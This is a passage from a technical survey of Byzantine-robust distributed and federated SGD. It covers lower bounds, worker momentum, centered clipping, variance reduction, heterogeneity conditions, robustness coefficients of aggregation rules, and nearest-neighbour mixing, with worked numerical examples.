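The theorem applies even if all workers share one loss. For every permutation-invariant method there is a μ-strongly convex problem on which the error after T rounds satisfies

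E[ℓ(x_T)] − ℓ* ≥ C · (f/n) · σ²/μ,

where C is a fixed positive constant and f is at least 4(1 + log T).

The proof constructs two problems that look identical to such a method. Both have one parameter x, and q stands for f/(6n).

- In the noisy problem everyone is honest. A worker's gradient is μx − σ/√q with probability q, and μx otherwise. The average is μx − σ√q, the variance is at most σ², and the minimum lies at x = σ√q/μ.
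- In the attacked problem the honest gradient is always exactly μx, so the minimum lies at x = 0. In each round the Byzantine workers draw at random how many vectors equal to μx − σ/√q the noisy problem would have produced, and that many of them send one.

For example, let n = 100, f = 24 and σ = μ = 1, so that q = 0.04. In both problems, the server receives about four vectors equal to x − 5 and about 96 equal to x in each round. The right answers are 0.2 in the noisy problem and 0 in the attacked one, so any output is at least 0.1 away from one of them.

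The imitation fails only if the noisy problem produces more than f unusual vectors in some round. The expected number per round is f/6, and the condition on f keeps the probability of failure over the whole run below one half. The two minima are σ√q/μ apart, so with a quadratic loss the error is of order (f/n)σ²/μ.

A server that tracks each worker across rounds can tell the problems apart. In the noisy problem, every worker sends x − 5 about 4% of the time. In the attacked problem, 24 workers send it in about one round in six on average, and the other 76 never do. The server can use this difference only because the same workers are Byzantine in every round. If a different set of f workers could be Byzantine in each round, the lower bound would apply to every method. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance, so that an attacker cannot keep changing its identity.

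Allen-Zhu and colleagues extended *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent*, the 2018 method that keeps a running total for each worker, to non-convex losses. Their version requires a hard limit on the noise, which even Gaussian noise exceeds. It also uses a worker's latest vector before deciding whether to exclude that worker. In a test by Karimireddy and colleagues, four Byzantine workers out of ten behaved well at first, then ruined the model in one round by sending random vectors with a standard deviation of 10⁸.

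### Worker momentum

A simpler remedy keeps the memory on the workers. Each honest worker sends a running average of its own gradients,

mᵢ,ₜ = β · mᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + (1 − β) · gᵢ,ₜ,

with β between 0 and 1, and the server applies a robust rule to these averages. Optimisers have long used such averages under the name of momentum. Here each worker must do the averaging before the server aggregates, since averaging afterwards leaves the method permutation-invariant.

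To see the effect on the noise, suppose the model stays fixed. After many rounds the running average is

mᵢ,ₜ = (1 − β)(gᵢ,ₜ + βgᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + β²gᵢ,ₜ₋₂ + …).

The noise in each gradient is independent, with variance at most σ², so the variance of the sum is at most

(1 − β)²(1 + β² + β⁴ + …)σ² = (1 − β)²/(1 − β²) · σ² = (1 − β)/(1 + β) · σ².

At β = 0.9 the variance is σ²/19, which makes the standard deviation about 4.4 times smaller. At β = 0.99 the variance is σ²/199. A false shift that stays the same in every round does not shrink. A shift of one original standard deviation used to be inconspicuous, but at β = 0.9 it lies about 4.4 of the new, smaller standard deviations from the honest mean.

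In the example with 100 workers, a median without memory returns x in both problems, but x is wrong in the noisy one. With β close to 1, nearly all workers in the noisy problem report about x − 0.2, while 76 workers in the attacked problem still report x, so the median is close to the right answer in both.

The running average also introduces bias, because it includes gradients computed at old models. The average age of a gradient in it is β/(1 − β) rounds, which is 9 rounds at β = 0.9 and 99 at β = 0.99. If the model moves by at most D in a round, smoothness limits the bias to LD · β/(1 − β). A larger β therefore requires smaller steps. Karimireddy and colleagues balance the two by setting 1 − β = 8Lγ, where γ is the step size, and shrinking both 1 − β and γ roughly like 1/√T, where T is the planned number of rounds. With a fixed β, their bound keeps a floor of order (1 − β)(f/n)σ², which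 is smaller than before but not zero.

With this choice, and with all workers sharing one loss, the average squared length of the gradient over T rounds is of order

√((σ²/T) · (1/n + f/n)).

The error no longer has a floor, so longer training keeps reducing it. The limit that Yin and colleagues proved still holds for a fixed dataset, but here every worker draws new examples in each round. Robustness still slows training. With 100 workers, 10 of them Byzantine, the bound is the same as for ordinary SGD with about nine workers, ignoring constants. In 2026 Ruan and colleagues proved that their bounds for the version with momentum are tight as well. All these proofs track the loss from round to round, which is not possible in the same way for min-max problems.

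In experiments that trained the image network ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, momentum generally helped every aggregation rule, especially against the two attacks of 2019. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault had independently observed this benefit experimentally but had not proved it.

### Centered clipping

Momentum still needs an aggregation rule whose error is small when the honest vectors are close together. Karimireddy and colleagues required the expected squared error to be at most c · (f/n) · ρ², where c is a constant and ρ² bounds the expected squared distance between two honest vectors. No rule can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor.

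Many popular rules do not meet this standard, because they estimate a typical vector instead of the mean. Suppose n is odd and each honest value is +1 or −1 with equal chance. The mean is 0, but the median and Krum always return +1 or −1, even if there are thousands of workers and none is Byzantine. Similarly, on a version of MNIST in which each digit was half as common as the one before, models trained with median-based rules stopped at 75% accuracy without any attack, because they had learned only the two most common digits.

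Their alternative, centered clipping, starts from a guess v, normally the previous round's aggregate, and moves it by

v ← v + (1/n) · Σ (gᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖gᵢ − v‖).

This is the ordinary average, except that a vector more than τ away from v is treated as if it were at distance τ in the same direction. A single worker can therefore move v by at most τ/n. In the seven-worker example from 2017–2018, with v = (3, 3) and τ = 2.5, the rule clips only the two Byzantine vectors. One step gives (2.53, 3.18), which is 0.95 away from the honest average of (3, 4).

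The rule takes one pass over the vectors, so it needs about as much computation as averaging. The difficulty is choosing τ, since a small value clips honest vectors too and a large one gives attackers more influence. The proof sets τ from the noise level, holds only for f up to n/10, and has a constant c of 4,000. Choosing τ was easier in practice, and Karimireddy and colleagues used τ = 100 in nearly all their experiments. The rule also stores only its own last aggregate, so it remains permutation-invariant. Without momentum, it too lost considerable accuracy against the "a little is enough" attack.

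### Any reasonable rule, with momentum

*Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* extended the result to any f below n/2 and to most of the older rules. The only requirement is that, for every set of n − f received vectors, the distance between the rule's output and the set's average be at most λ times the largest distance between two vectors in the set. The coordinate-wise median, trimmed mean, geometric median and a variant of Krum meet this requirement, each with its own λ. No rule can have a λ below f/(n − f).

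The proof separates two quantities. Drift is the distance of each honest running average from their common mean, and deviation is the distance of that mean from the true gradient. Raising β lowers the drift but increases the deviation. The loss alone does not capture this trade-off, so the proof follows the loss plus a multiple of the squared deviation. The resulting error is of order

√((σ²/T) · (1/(n − f) + λ²(n − f))).

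Minimum-diameter averaging has the smallest λ in the comparison, 2f/(n − f). It averages the n − f vectors whose largest mutual distance is smallest. For a fixed small f, its bound improves with n as in ordinary SGD, but it has to search all subsets of that size, which Krum was designed to avoid. The bounds for Krum, the geometric median and the coordinate-wise median get worse as n grows. This may be partly an artefact, since the largest distance between honest vectors is a crude measure of their spread when there are many of them.

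The experiments comprised 7,560 runs on three image datasets. With momentum of β = 0.99 and a rule that meets the definition, accuracy stayed close to the level without attackers under all four attacks tested, with five Byzantine workers out of 15 or 25. Without momentum, "a little is enough" could still do serious damage even when the rule met the definition. Momentum was also unreliable without such a rule. Centered clipping, which probably does not meet the definition, gave erratic results, as strong momentum protected it against "a little is enough" but made it much worse against workers with false labels.

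### Removing the noise itself

Momentum averages the noise away over time. Variance reduction is an older family of methods from optimisation that removes it by reusing gradients of the same examples. *Federated Variance-Reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent with Robustness to Byzantine Attacks* (2019) brought it to this problem because less noise makes false messages easier to spot. The method, Byrd-SAGA, combines the geometric median with a variance-reduction method called SAGA. Each worker keeps a table of the most recent gradient it computed for every one of its examples. In each round it

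1. picks an example at random and computes its gradient at the current model,
2. subtracts the old gradient of that example and adds the average of the whole table,
3. sends the result and updates the table.

The message is correct on average, and its noise comes only from the difference between new and old gradients, which shrinks to zero as the model settles. The main drawback is memory use. With 10,000 examples and a million parameters, a general-purpose table holds ten billion numbers, or 40 gigabytes at four bytes each. The method also needs a fixed dataset that workers can revisit.

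Gorbunov, Horváth and colleagues (2022), in *Variance Reduction is an Antidote to Byzantine Workers*, pointed out that the theory of Byrd-SAGA covers only strongly convex losses and that its guaranteed speed is worse than that of SAGA on a single machine, even without attackers. Their own method, Byz-VR-MARINA, needs no table. In most rounds each worker takes a batch of b examples, computes how much their average gradient has changed since the previous model, and adds this change to the server's last aggregated vector. Occasionally, with probability b/m for a worker with m examples, all workers compute exact gradients over their full datasets instead. The server applies a robust rule in both cases. (The workers can also compress their messages.)

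Byz-VR-MARINA keeps no running record of each worker. It uses the change in a gradient between two nearby models, which is small and so has little noise, and occasional exact gradients, which stop errors from accumulating. With m = 10,000 examples per worker and a batch size of b = 100, a full pass happens about once in 100 rounds, and a worker computes about 300 example gradients per round on average, three times as many as in plain SGD. The lower bound does not apply to this method because it assumes workers can never obtain an exact gradient.

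Karimireddy and colleagues also analysed a method between momentum and full variance reduction, which corrects the running average for the movement of the model:

dᵢ,ₜ = gᵢ,ₜ(xₜ) + β · (dᵢ,ₜ₋₁ − gᵢ,ₜ(xₜ₋₁)).

Both gradients on the right come from the same batch, so the correction removes most of the bias from old models. The next table compares how many rounds each method needs to reduce the gradient norm to at most ε, when ε is small and all workers share one loss. It shows only the dependence on ε.

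| Method | Rounds, in order of magnitude | Extra cost for each worker |
|---|---|---|
| Robust rule alone | may never get there | none |
| Worker momentum | 1/ε⁴ | stores one extra vector |
| Corrected momentum | 1/ε³ | two gradients per batch |
| Byz-VR-MARINA | 1/ε² | two gradients per batch, occasional full passes |

Halving ε multiplies the number of rounds by 16 with worker momentum and by 4 with Byz-VR-MARINA. The faster methods also need a stronger form of smoothness, which limits how much the gradient of each example changes between models. Full passes over the dataset are impractical when it is huge or keeps growing, and Malinovskii's thesis analyses the method without them.

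Variance reduction removes only the noise from sampling within each worker's data. *Byzantine-Robust Variance-Reduced Federated Learning over Distributed Non-i.i.d. Data* (2020) combined SAGA and the geometric median with a resampling step meant to reduce the differences between workers. Training quickly came close to the best model, but an error remained that depends on the number of Byzantine workers.

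## When honest workers hold different data, 2020–2026

Momentum and variance reduction shrink the noise in honest gradients until false vectors stand out, but they don't remove differences caused by the workers' data. Suppose 20 hospitals train a model together and one of them treats mostly children. Even if that hospital computes its gradient on all its records, the gradient will differ from the others in much the same direction every round. A worker running the "a little is enough" attack also deviates slightly and persistently, so information from past rounds may not help the server tell the attacker from the hospital.

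Excluding the hospital can raise the honest average loss, which includes its patients. A model trained without it may fit adults well and children badly.

### The same messages, two possible sets of honest workers

Take 20 workers, at most two of them Byzantine, and a model with one parameter x. Eighteen workers report the gradient x, which belongs to the loss ½x². The other two report x − 9, which belongs to the loss ½(x − 9)². The server has two ways to explain this:

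- The two outliers are Byzantine. All honest workers then have the same loss, and the honest average loss has its minimum at x = 0.
- The two outliers are honest, and two of the other eighteen are Byzantine workers that follow the protocol with made-up data. Sixteen honest workers then have their minimum at 0 and two have it at 9, so the honest average loss has its minimum at x = 1.

Under both explanations, the server receives the same 20 messages for any model it sends out, so it ends up with the same model. That model is at least ½ away from 0 or from 1, so under one of the two explanations the squared gradient of the honest average loss is at least ¼. Larger batches, momentum and variance reduction make no difference, because every gradient is exact and every worker is consistent from round to round.

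The damage grows with how much honest workers can differ. If the outliers reported x − 9,000, the two possible minima would be 1,000 apart. Any guarantee therefore requires a limit on these differences, called a heterogeneity assumption.

### Measuring the differences

The simplest such limit caps the spread of the honest gradients at a constant G² for every model x, where the spread is their mean squared distance from their average. If the outliers in the example are honest, the spread is 8 at every x. The same calculation for any n and f shows that no method can guarantee a squared gradient below (G²/4) · f/(n − 2f), which is again ¼ in the example.

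A constant limit G on the spread of honest workers' gradients rules out some ordinary problems. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues showed this for least-squares regression in *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023). Two honest workers each hold one example with input a and target b, and the loss at parameter x is ½(ax − b)². The first worker has a = 1 and b = 0, which gives a gradient of x, while the second has a = 0 and b = 1, which gives a gradient of zero. The spread is x²/4, which grows without limit as x moves away from zero, so no constant G can bound it.

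They therefore used a weaker condition, already common in work without Byzantine workers. Honest workers have (G, B) heterogeneity if, at every x,

(1/(n − f)) · Σ ‖∇ℓᵢ(x) − ∇ℓ(x)‖² ≤ G² + B²‖∇ℓ(x)‖²,

where the sum runs over the honest workers. The spread may now grow with the length of the average gradient. In the least-squares example the average gradient is x/2, so the condition holds with G = 0 and B = 1.

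Ruan and colleagues interpret G as a mismatch between the workers' minima and B as a difference in the scale of their gradients. The average honest gradient is zero at the minimum of the honest average loss, so G² must be at least the spread of the honest gradients there. G can be zero even when the data differ. For example, a very large model may fit every worker's data perfectly, so that all the honest gradients are zero at the same point.

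Suppose each honest worker's loss is convex and smooth with a constant of at most L_max, and the average of these losses satisfies the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition with constant μ. Then G² can be twice the spread at the minimum, and B² can be 2L_max/μ − 1, which is 199 when L_max/μ is 100.

### Fewer than half

B also limits how many Byzantine workers a method can survive. Allouah and colleagues proved that no method can give any guarantee once f/n reaches

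1/(2 + B²).

This breakdown point is the familiar 1/2 when B = 0, 1/6 when B = 2, and about 0.5% when B² = 199.

Their proof also compares two possible sets of honest workers, but adds a group whose losses are nearly flat. The argument is easiest to follow if those losses are completely flat. In an example with 20 workers, four have the loss ½(x − z)² and four have the loss ½x². The other twelve have data with no bearing on x, as hospitals might if they had never treated the disease that x concerns, so their gradient is always zero. Four of the 20 workers are Byzantine. The right answer is 0 if these are the four with their minimum at z, and z if they are the four with their minimum at 0, but the messages are the same in both cases.

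In either case, four of the sixteen honest workers have some gradient u and the other twelve have a gradient of zero. The average is u/4 and the spread is 3u²/16, so the condition holds with G = 0 and B² = 3 however large z is, and the error can be arbitrarily large. With B² = 3 the breakdown point is 1/5, or four of the 20 workers. Honest workers outnumber Byzantine ones by four to one, but only four honest workers have data that bear on x, as many as there are Byzantine workers.

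With fewer Byzantine workers than this, B forces the flat group to have some curvature, and G then limits how far apart the two minima can be. For any method there is a problem on which the final model x̂ has

‖∇ℓ(x̂)‖² ≥ (G²/4) · f/(n − (2 + B²)f).

For strongly convex losses, ℓ(x̂) exceeds the lowest loss by at least G²/(8μ) times the same fraction. The table gives the lower bound on the squared gradient for n = 20 and G = 1.

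| Byzantine workers f | B = 0 | B = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.014 | 0.018 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.0625 |
| 3 | 0.054 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.083 | no guarantee possible |
| 9 | 1.125 | no guarantee possible |

With B = 2, a third Byzantine worker multiplies the unavoidable error by six, and a fourth removes any guarantee. These figures are for the hardest problem with the given G and B. A particular training problem can be much easier, because both constants must hold at every x, including models that training never reaches.

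Experiments had already suggested that robust methods fail well before half of the workers are Byzantine. Allouah and colleagues trained a simple classifier on MNIST with ten honest workers, each holding images from a single class, and between one and nine Byzantine workers that sent gradients with the sign reversed. They tested the trimmed mean, Krum and both medians, each preceded by nearest-neighbour mixing (explained below). All four failed to converge once more than a quarter of the workers were Byzantine. A breakdown point of one quarter would correspond to B² = 2. The agreement between the rules is suggestive, but tests of four rules against one attack cannot show that every method would fail there.

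They also checked whether the new condition gives useful error bounds. On the MNIST task, they estimated the constants with a heuristic, and the bound using G alone was far larger than the one using both G and B. On a least-squares task with 20 honest workers, where they could compute L and μ exactly, the predicted error followed the shape of the observed error on a logarithmic scale. But when more than a quarter of the workers were Byzantine, the predicted error exceeded the loss of the untrained model, so it was useless as a guarantee.

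### The robustness coefficient

These limits apply to every method. How close a method comes to them depends on its aggregation rule, and *Fixing by Mixing* introduced the measure that most later work uses. A rule F has robustness coefficient κ if, for any vectors g₁, …, gₙ and any set S of n − f of them,

‖F(g₁, …, gₙ) − ḡ‖² ≤ κ · (1/(n − f)) · Σ ‖gᵢ − ḡ‖²,

where ḡ is the average of the vectors in S and the sum runs over S. In words, the squared error is at most κ times the spread of the honest vectors. The inequality must hold for every S because the server does not know which set is the honest one.

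No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f). To see why, let n − f of the vectors be 0 and the other f be 1. If S consists of the zeros, its spread is zero, so the rule must output exactly 0. But S could also consist of the f ones and n − 2f of the zeros. Its average is then f/(n − f) and its spread is f(n − 2f)/(n − f)². Dividing the squared error by the spread gives f/(n − 2f).

The next table shows the proven upper bounds on κ, where r = f/(n − 2f). Gaucher and colleagues proposed the Huber-type rule, a relative of centered clipping, in 2026. The Krum entry is for the variant that counts one more neighbour.

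| Rule | κ is at most | n = 20, f = 2 | n = 200, f = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 6(1 + r) | 6.75 | 6.06 |
| Geometric or coordinate-wise median | 4(1 + r)² | 5.06 | 4.08 |
| Trimmed mean | 6r(1 + r) | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| Huber-type rule | 2f/(n − 3f) | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| Limit for any rule | r | 0.125 | 0.01 |

None of these bounds gets worse as n grows with f/n fixed. The older bound for the coordinate-wise median did, but *Fixing by Mixing* showed that this was because the earlier proof was loose. The older coefficient λ measures the error relative to the largest distance between two honest vectors, and a rule with coefficient κ has a λ of at most √(κ/2). For the coordinate-wise median with two Byzantine workers out of 200 and a large model, this lowers the bound on λ from about 14 to 1.4. The dimension still matters, though, because the spread sums differences over all coordinates.

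The trimmed mean and the Huber-type rule improve as Byzantine workers become rarer, while Krum and the medians do not. Suppose nine honest workers send −1, nine send +1, and two Byzantine workers also send +1. The honest average is 0 and the spread is 1, but Krum and both medians return +1, so their κ is at least 1. The same bound holds for any number of honest workers split equally between −1 and +1.

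Proofs that training converges also require κB² < 1. For a rule with the smallest possible κ, this condition is equivalent to f/n < 1/(2 + B²), so such a rule achieves the best possible breakdown point. Existing rules do not reach it. With n = 20 and B = 2, κ must be below 0.25. At f = 2, none of the rules in the table has a proven κ that low, although the lower bound on κ is below 0.25 even at f = 3. At f = 1, the Huber-type rule meets the condition, with κ ≤ 0.12, but the trimmed mean's proven bound of κ ≤ 0.35 is too high.

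Worker momentum does not help with the part of the error floor that comes from heterogeneity. In the tight bounds of Ruan and colleagues, that part is of order κG²/(1 − κB²) with or without momentum.

### Mixing the vectors before aggregation

One remedy is to average some of the vectors first, which makes them more alike. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proposed a random version, bucketing, in a paper published in 2022. *Fixing by Mixing* describes it in these steps:

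1. Put the n received vectors in random order.
2. Cut the list into buckets of s vectors.
3. Average each bucket, and apply a robust rule to the averages.

Averaging honest vectors in random buckets of size s reduces their variance by a factor of roughly s, but one Byzantine vector can corrupt its bucket's average. With n = 20 workers, f = 2 of them Byzantine, and s = 4, the aggregation rule receives five averages, of which two may be corrupted. The Byzantine share can therefore rise from 10% to 40%. Keeping it below half requires s < n/(2f).

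Bucketing reduces the expected squared error of Krum and the medians to the order of f/n times the spread, which is the best possible. This improvement is an average over random orderings, but κ measures the worst case. For any given ordering, there are honest vectors that bucketing does not help. If every bucket contains s identical vectors, the bucket averages are as spread out as the original vectors. *Fixing by Mixing* argues that attackers can do the most harm in such rounds. The paper proposes a rival method, but the calculation is easy to check.

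Their method, nearest-neighbour mixing, involves no chance:

1. For each received vector, find the n − f vectors closest to it, counting the vector itself.
2. Replace the vector with the average of those n − f vectors.
3. Apply a robust rule to the n mixed vectors.

In the divided example, n − f is 18. Each +1 is replaced by the average of eleven +1 vectors, including the two false ones, and seven −1 vectors, which is 4/18 ≈ 0.22. Each −1 is replaced by the average of nine −1 vectors, including itself, and nine +1 vectors, which is 0. The median of the mixed values is 0.22 instead of 1, which reduces the squared error from 1 to about 0.05.

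The proof relies on the large overlap between any two sets of n − f vectors. A worker's nearest neighbours can differ from the honest set in at most f members, and any Byzantine vector among them is no further away than the honest vector it displaced. Mixing therefore leaves each honest worker's vector close to the honest average. The spread of these mixed vectors, plus the squared distance by which their average has moved, is at most 8f/(n − f) times the original spread. If the rule had coefficient κ before, its new coefficient is at most

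(8f/(n − f)) · (κ + 1).

For a rule whose κ stays bounded, this bound is of order f/n, the best possible. The constant 8 is large enough that the bound doesn't show the benefit of mixing in small clusters. With n = 20 and f = 2, mixing raises the bound for the geometric median from 5.06 to 5.39 and the bound for the trimmed mean from 0.84 to 1.64. With n = 200 and f = 2, it lowers the geometric median's bound from 4.08 to 0.41. The computation needed for mixing grows with n²d, as Krum's does.

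In practice, mixing helped even where the bound predicts no gain. *Fixing by Mixing* reports experiments on MNIST with 17 workers, four of them Byzantine, and with the digits divided very unevenly among the honest workers. All runs used worker momentum. The table shows the accuracy under the most damaging of five attacks. Without Byzantine workers, ordinary averaging reached 98%.

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbour mixing |
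|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10% | 36% | 70% |
| Geometric median | 58% | 40% | 75% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19% | 43% | 75% |
| Trimmed mean | 27% | 43% | 79% |

For the trimmed mean with these n and f, the bound on κ rises from about 3.9 to 11.9 with mixing, yet the worst accuracy nearly tripled. The bound is evidently a poor guide to which method works better in a cluster of this size. (Bucketing gave the last two rules identical results, probably because buckets of two leave nine averages, and dropping four from each end leaves only the median.)

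The accuracies are the highest each run reached during training, so the final models may have been worse. Mixing was not best against every attack. Against "a little is enough", the geometric median reached 92% alone and 81% with mixing, and against three of the other attacks it did better with bucketing than with mixing. Mixing's advantage was that no attack reduced its accuracy below 70%. A server cannot choose its rule to suit an attack it has not seen, so the worst case is probably the fairest comparison.

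### MultiKrum between two bounds

MultiKrum also averages vectors, but only after selecting them by their Krum scores. Its κ was unknown until Bareilles and colleagues bounded it above and below in 2026. They defined a rule's exact coefficient as the largest possible ratio of squared error to honest spread. The ratio for any single example is therefore a lower bound, while an upper bound requires a proof covering all inputs.

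With n = 20, f = 2 and the largest permitted number of selected vectors, m = 18, MultiKrum's coefficient lies between 0.5 and 2.62. Krum's lies between 1 and 6.56, an upper bound slightly tighter than the 6.75 in the table above. The ranges overlap, so the bounds do not prove that MultiKrum is better for these values. With n = 200 and f = 2, MultiKrum's range is 0.04 to 1.33 and Krum's is 1 to 5.89.

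The lower bound for MultiKrum comes from a simple example with 20 workers. Two honest workers send −1, sixteen honest workers send 0, and two Byzantine workers send a value just below 1. The Byzantine values get better scores than the −1s because they are slightly closer to the zeros. MultiKrum therefore discards both −1s and returns the average of the rest, about 0.11, while the honest average is about −0.11. The error is twice the distance between the honest average and 0, which makes the coefficient at least 4f/(n − 2f), four times the lower bound that applies to every rule.

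As Byzantine workers become rare, the upper bound for MultiKrum approaches 1 and the lower bound approaches 0, so it remains open whether MultiKrum improves in proportion to f/n, as the trimmed mean does. When Byzantine workers are very rare, the number of selected vectors, m, must exceed about 17% of n before the upper bound improves on Krum's. The exact coefficients for the trimmed mean and the two medians are also unknown, since the published values are tight only up to constant factors.

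### Where G and B come from

Better rules reduce κ, but G and B depend on the data, and most of the theory assumes values for them. Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression*, instead derived them for regression from a statistical model of the data. In their model, each honest worker i has its own true parameter xᵢ*, and its targets are b = xᵢ*a plus noise. In every round, the worker draws N fresh examples and computes the gradient of the squared error on them.

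Suppose two honest workers have true parameters 1 and 3, and a² averages 1 for both. With unlimited data, worker i has the gradient 2(x − xᵢ*). The gradients are 18 and 14 at x = 10, and 198 and 194 at x = 100. The spread, measured as variance, is 4 in both cases, so B is zero. Now suppose the workers draw only a few examples, and a² averages 1.1 in the first worker's batch and 0.9 in the second's. Ignoring noise in the targets, the gradients at x = 100 become 217.8 and 174.6, and the spread rises to about 467. The part of the spread that grows with x comes entirely from sampling error in the inputs, and more examples reduce it.

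In general, Toso and colleagues find that

- G² is of the order of the average squared distance between the honest workers' true parameters, plus a noise term that shrinks like 1/N
- B² is of order 1/N, up to logarithmic factors and a factor for the size of the inputs

This relaxes the condition κB² < 1. The theorem requires each worker to draw enough fresh examples to make B small, rather than limiting the number of Byzantine workers for a given B. Any fixed κ is then acceptable, and f only has to be below n/2. The error from differences between the workers' true parameters remains, multiplied by κ, however many examples they draw.

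The result does not contradict the breakdown point of Allouah and colleagues, whose proof needs some workers with steep losses and others with nearly flat ones. Toso and colleagues exclude such problems by assuming that every honest worker's inputs have the identity matrix as their covariance, which gives all the honest losses the same curvature. Still, the older general formula was too pessimistic in this case. The true B is zero, but the formula gives B² = 1 and a breakdown point of one third, even with unlimited data.

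Equal covariances are a strong assumption for workers whose data differ. Toso and colleagues note that rescaling the inputs can make the covariances equal if the covariance is known. But if each worker rescales by its own covariance, the same parameter vector can represent different models for different workers. Two hospitals with identical true parameters could have different ones after rescaling, which would move the heterogeneity from B into G.

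The proof also requires inputs of bounded length and noise without heavy tails. Each worker needs fresh examples in every round, and the number needed grows at least with the square of the number of inputs. With 100 inputs, that is about 10,000 examples per worker per round, before constants and logarithms. A hospital with a fixed set of records cannot supply new ones each round, and Toso and colleagues leave the reuse of old data to future work.

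They prove a similar result for nonlinear regression, where G depends on the differences between the workers' true functions. The result assumes that all honest workers draw their inputs from the same distribution, that the model's output changes at a bounded rate with its parameters, and that the honest average loss satisfies the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition. The number of fresh examples needed per round now grows in proportion to the number of model parameters, which is impractical for a large neural network.

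## Treating Byzantine workers as gradient error, 2023–2026

The robustness coefficient κ bounds the error of an aggregation rule by the spread of the honest vectors, and (G, B) heterogeneity bounds that spread. In February 2026 Gaucher and colleagues combined the two into a single bound on the gradient error that no longer refers to Byzantine workers. This is the main reason results carry over so easily from one minimisation method to another.

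### From attackers to an error bound

Suppose every honest worker i sends its exact gradient ∇ℓᵢ(x), and the server applies a rule with coefficient κ to the n vectors it receives. Call the output v. The definition of κ, applied to the honest workers, gives

‖v − ∇ℓ(x)‖² ≤ κ · (1/(n − f)) · Σ ‖∇ℓᵢ(x) − ∇ℓ(x)‖².

The right-hand side is κ times the honest spread, which is at most G² + B²‖∇ℓ(x)‖². Therefore

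‖v − ∇ℓ(x)‖² ≤ κG² + κB²‖∇ℓ(x)‖².

This completes the proof. Whatever the Byzantine workers send, the server ends up with an inexact gradient, meaning an estimate whose squared error is at most κG² (the absolute error) plus κB² (the relative error) times the squared norm of the true gradient. Optimisation theorists have studied inexact gradients for well over a decade, for reasons unrelated to attackers.

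Before this lemma, theorists usually analysed a robust version of a method by carrying extra error terms through every line of the ordinary proof. This is easy for gradient descent but cumbersome for methods with longer proofs. With the lemma, they can substitute κG² and κB² into an existing theorem about inexact gradients.

The lemma uses only a limit on how far v can be from the true gradient, and no information about which worker sent what. For exact gradients, this loses at most a constant factor, which Gaucher and colleagues found somewhat surprising.

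### Why the loss still falls

The basic convergence proof is short. It assumes an L-smooth loss and a step size γ of at most 1/L. The server moves from x to x − γv, and e = v − ∇ℓ(x) is the error.

1. Smoothness implies ℓ(x − γv) ≤ ℓ(x) − γ⟨∇ℓ(x), v⟩ + (Lγ²/2)‖v‖².
2. Since Lγ ≤ 1, the last term is at most (γ/2)‖v‖².
3. Expanding ‖v − ∇ℓ(x)‖² shows that −⟨∇ℓ(x), v⟩ + ½‖v‖² equals ½‖e‖² − ½‖∇ℓ(x)‖². So ℓ(x − γv) ≤ ℓ(x) − (γ/2)(‖∇ℓ(x)‖² − ‖e‖²).
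4. The lemma bounds ‖e‖², which gives ℓ(x − γv) ≤ ℓ(x) − (γ/2)((1 − κB²)‖∇ℓ(x)‖² − κG²).
5. Add this up over T rounds. The loss cannot fall by more than the initial gap Δ₀ = ℓ(x₀) − ℓ*, so (γ/2)(1 − κB²) · Σ ‖∇ℓ(xₜ)‖² ≤ Δ₀ + (γ/2)TκG².
6. If κB² < 1, dividing by (γ/2)(1 − κB²)T bounds the average squared gradient norm over the run by

(2Δ₀/(γT) + κG²)/(1 − κB²).

With 20 workers, one of them Byzantine, the Huber-type rule has κ = 2/17 ≈ 0.12. This example uses G = 1, B = 2 and L = γ = 1, so the relative error κB² is about 0.47. The table shows what step 3 guarantees for one round.

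| Squared gradient norm | Squared error, at most | Effect on the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.00 | falls by at least 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.59 | falls by at least 0.21 |
| 0.22 | 0.22 | does not rise |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | may rise by up to 0.03 |

Progress is guaranteed while the squared gradient norm is above the floor κG²/(1 − κB²) = 0.22. With Δ₀ = 10, the bound on the average squared gradient norm is 0.60 after 100 rounds, 0.26 after 1,000 and 0.23 after 10,000.

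The proof depends on two facts about minimisation. The loss measures progress, so the gains and setbacks of all rounds add up in a single account, and the total gain cannot exceed Δ₀. And a gradient with any relative error below 1 still lowers the loss when the absolute error is small enough, because an error shorter than the gradient cannot turn it by 90 degrees or more. (Min-max problems have no such loss, and there the argument fails at step 1.)

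If the loss also satisfies the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, we can replace ‖∇ℓ(x)‖² in step 4 by 2μ(ℓ(x) − ℓ*). The gap aₜ = ℓ(xₜ) − ℓ* then follows the recursion from the beginning of this account, aₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 − q)aₜ + c, with q = γμ(1 − κB²) and c = γκG²/2. Its floor is

c/q = κG²/(2μ(1 − κB²)).

Gaucher and colleagues obtained the same floor, up to a factor of two, by substituting the lemma into Ajalloeian and Stich's 2020 theorem on SGD with biased gradients.

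### How close this comes to the limit

If a rule attained the smallest possible κ, f/(n − 2f), the floor would be

(G²/(2μ)) · f/(n − (2 + B²)f),

which is exactly four times the lower bound that Allouah and colleagues proved for every possible method. So with the best conceivable rule and exact gradients, plain gradient descent would leave at most a factor of four for any cleverer algorithm to gain in final accuracy.

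Among the rules that Gaucher and colleagues compare, their Huber-type rule comes closest to this. It also settles the problem of choosing the threshold τ in centered clipping:

1. Start from any guess y.
2. Set τ to the distance between y and the vector that is 2f-th furthest from it.
3. Shorten every difference gᵢ − y that is longer than τ to length τ. Add up all n differences, divide by n − f, and add the result to y.
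4. Repeat from step 2.

The server needs to know f but not the noise level. Each repetition multiplies the effect of a bad starting guess on the squared error by at most 2f/(n − f), which is 0.22 for n = 20 and f = 2, so a few repetitions are enough. In the seven-worker example from 2017–2018, three repetitions from the coordinate-wise median (2, 4) give about (2.37, 3.42), which is 0.86 from the honest average.

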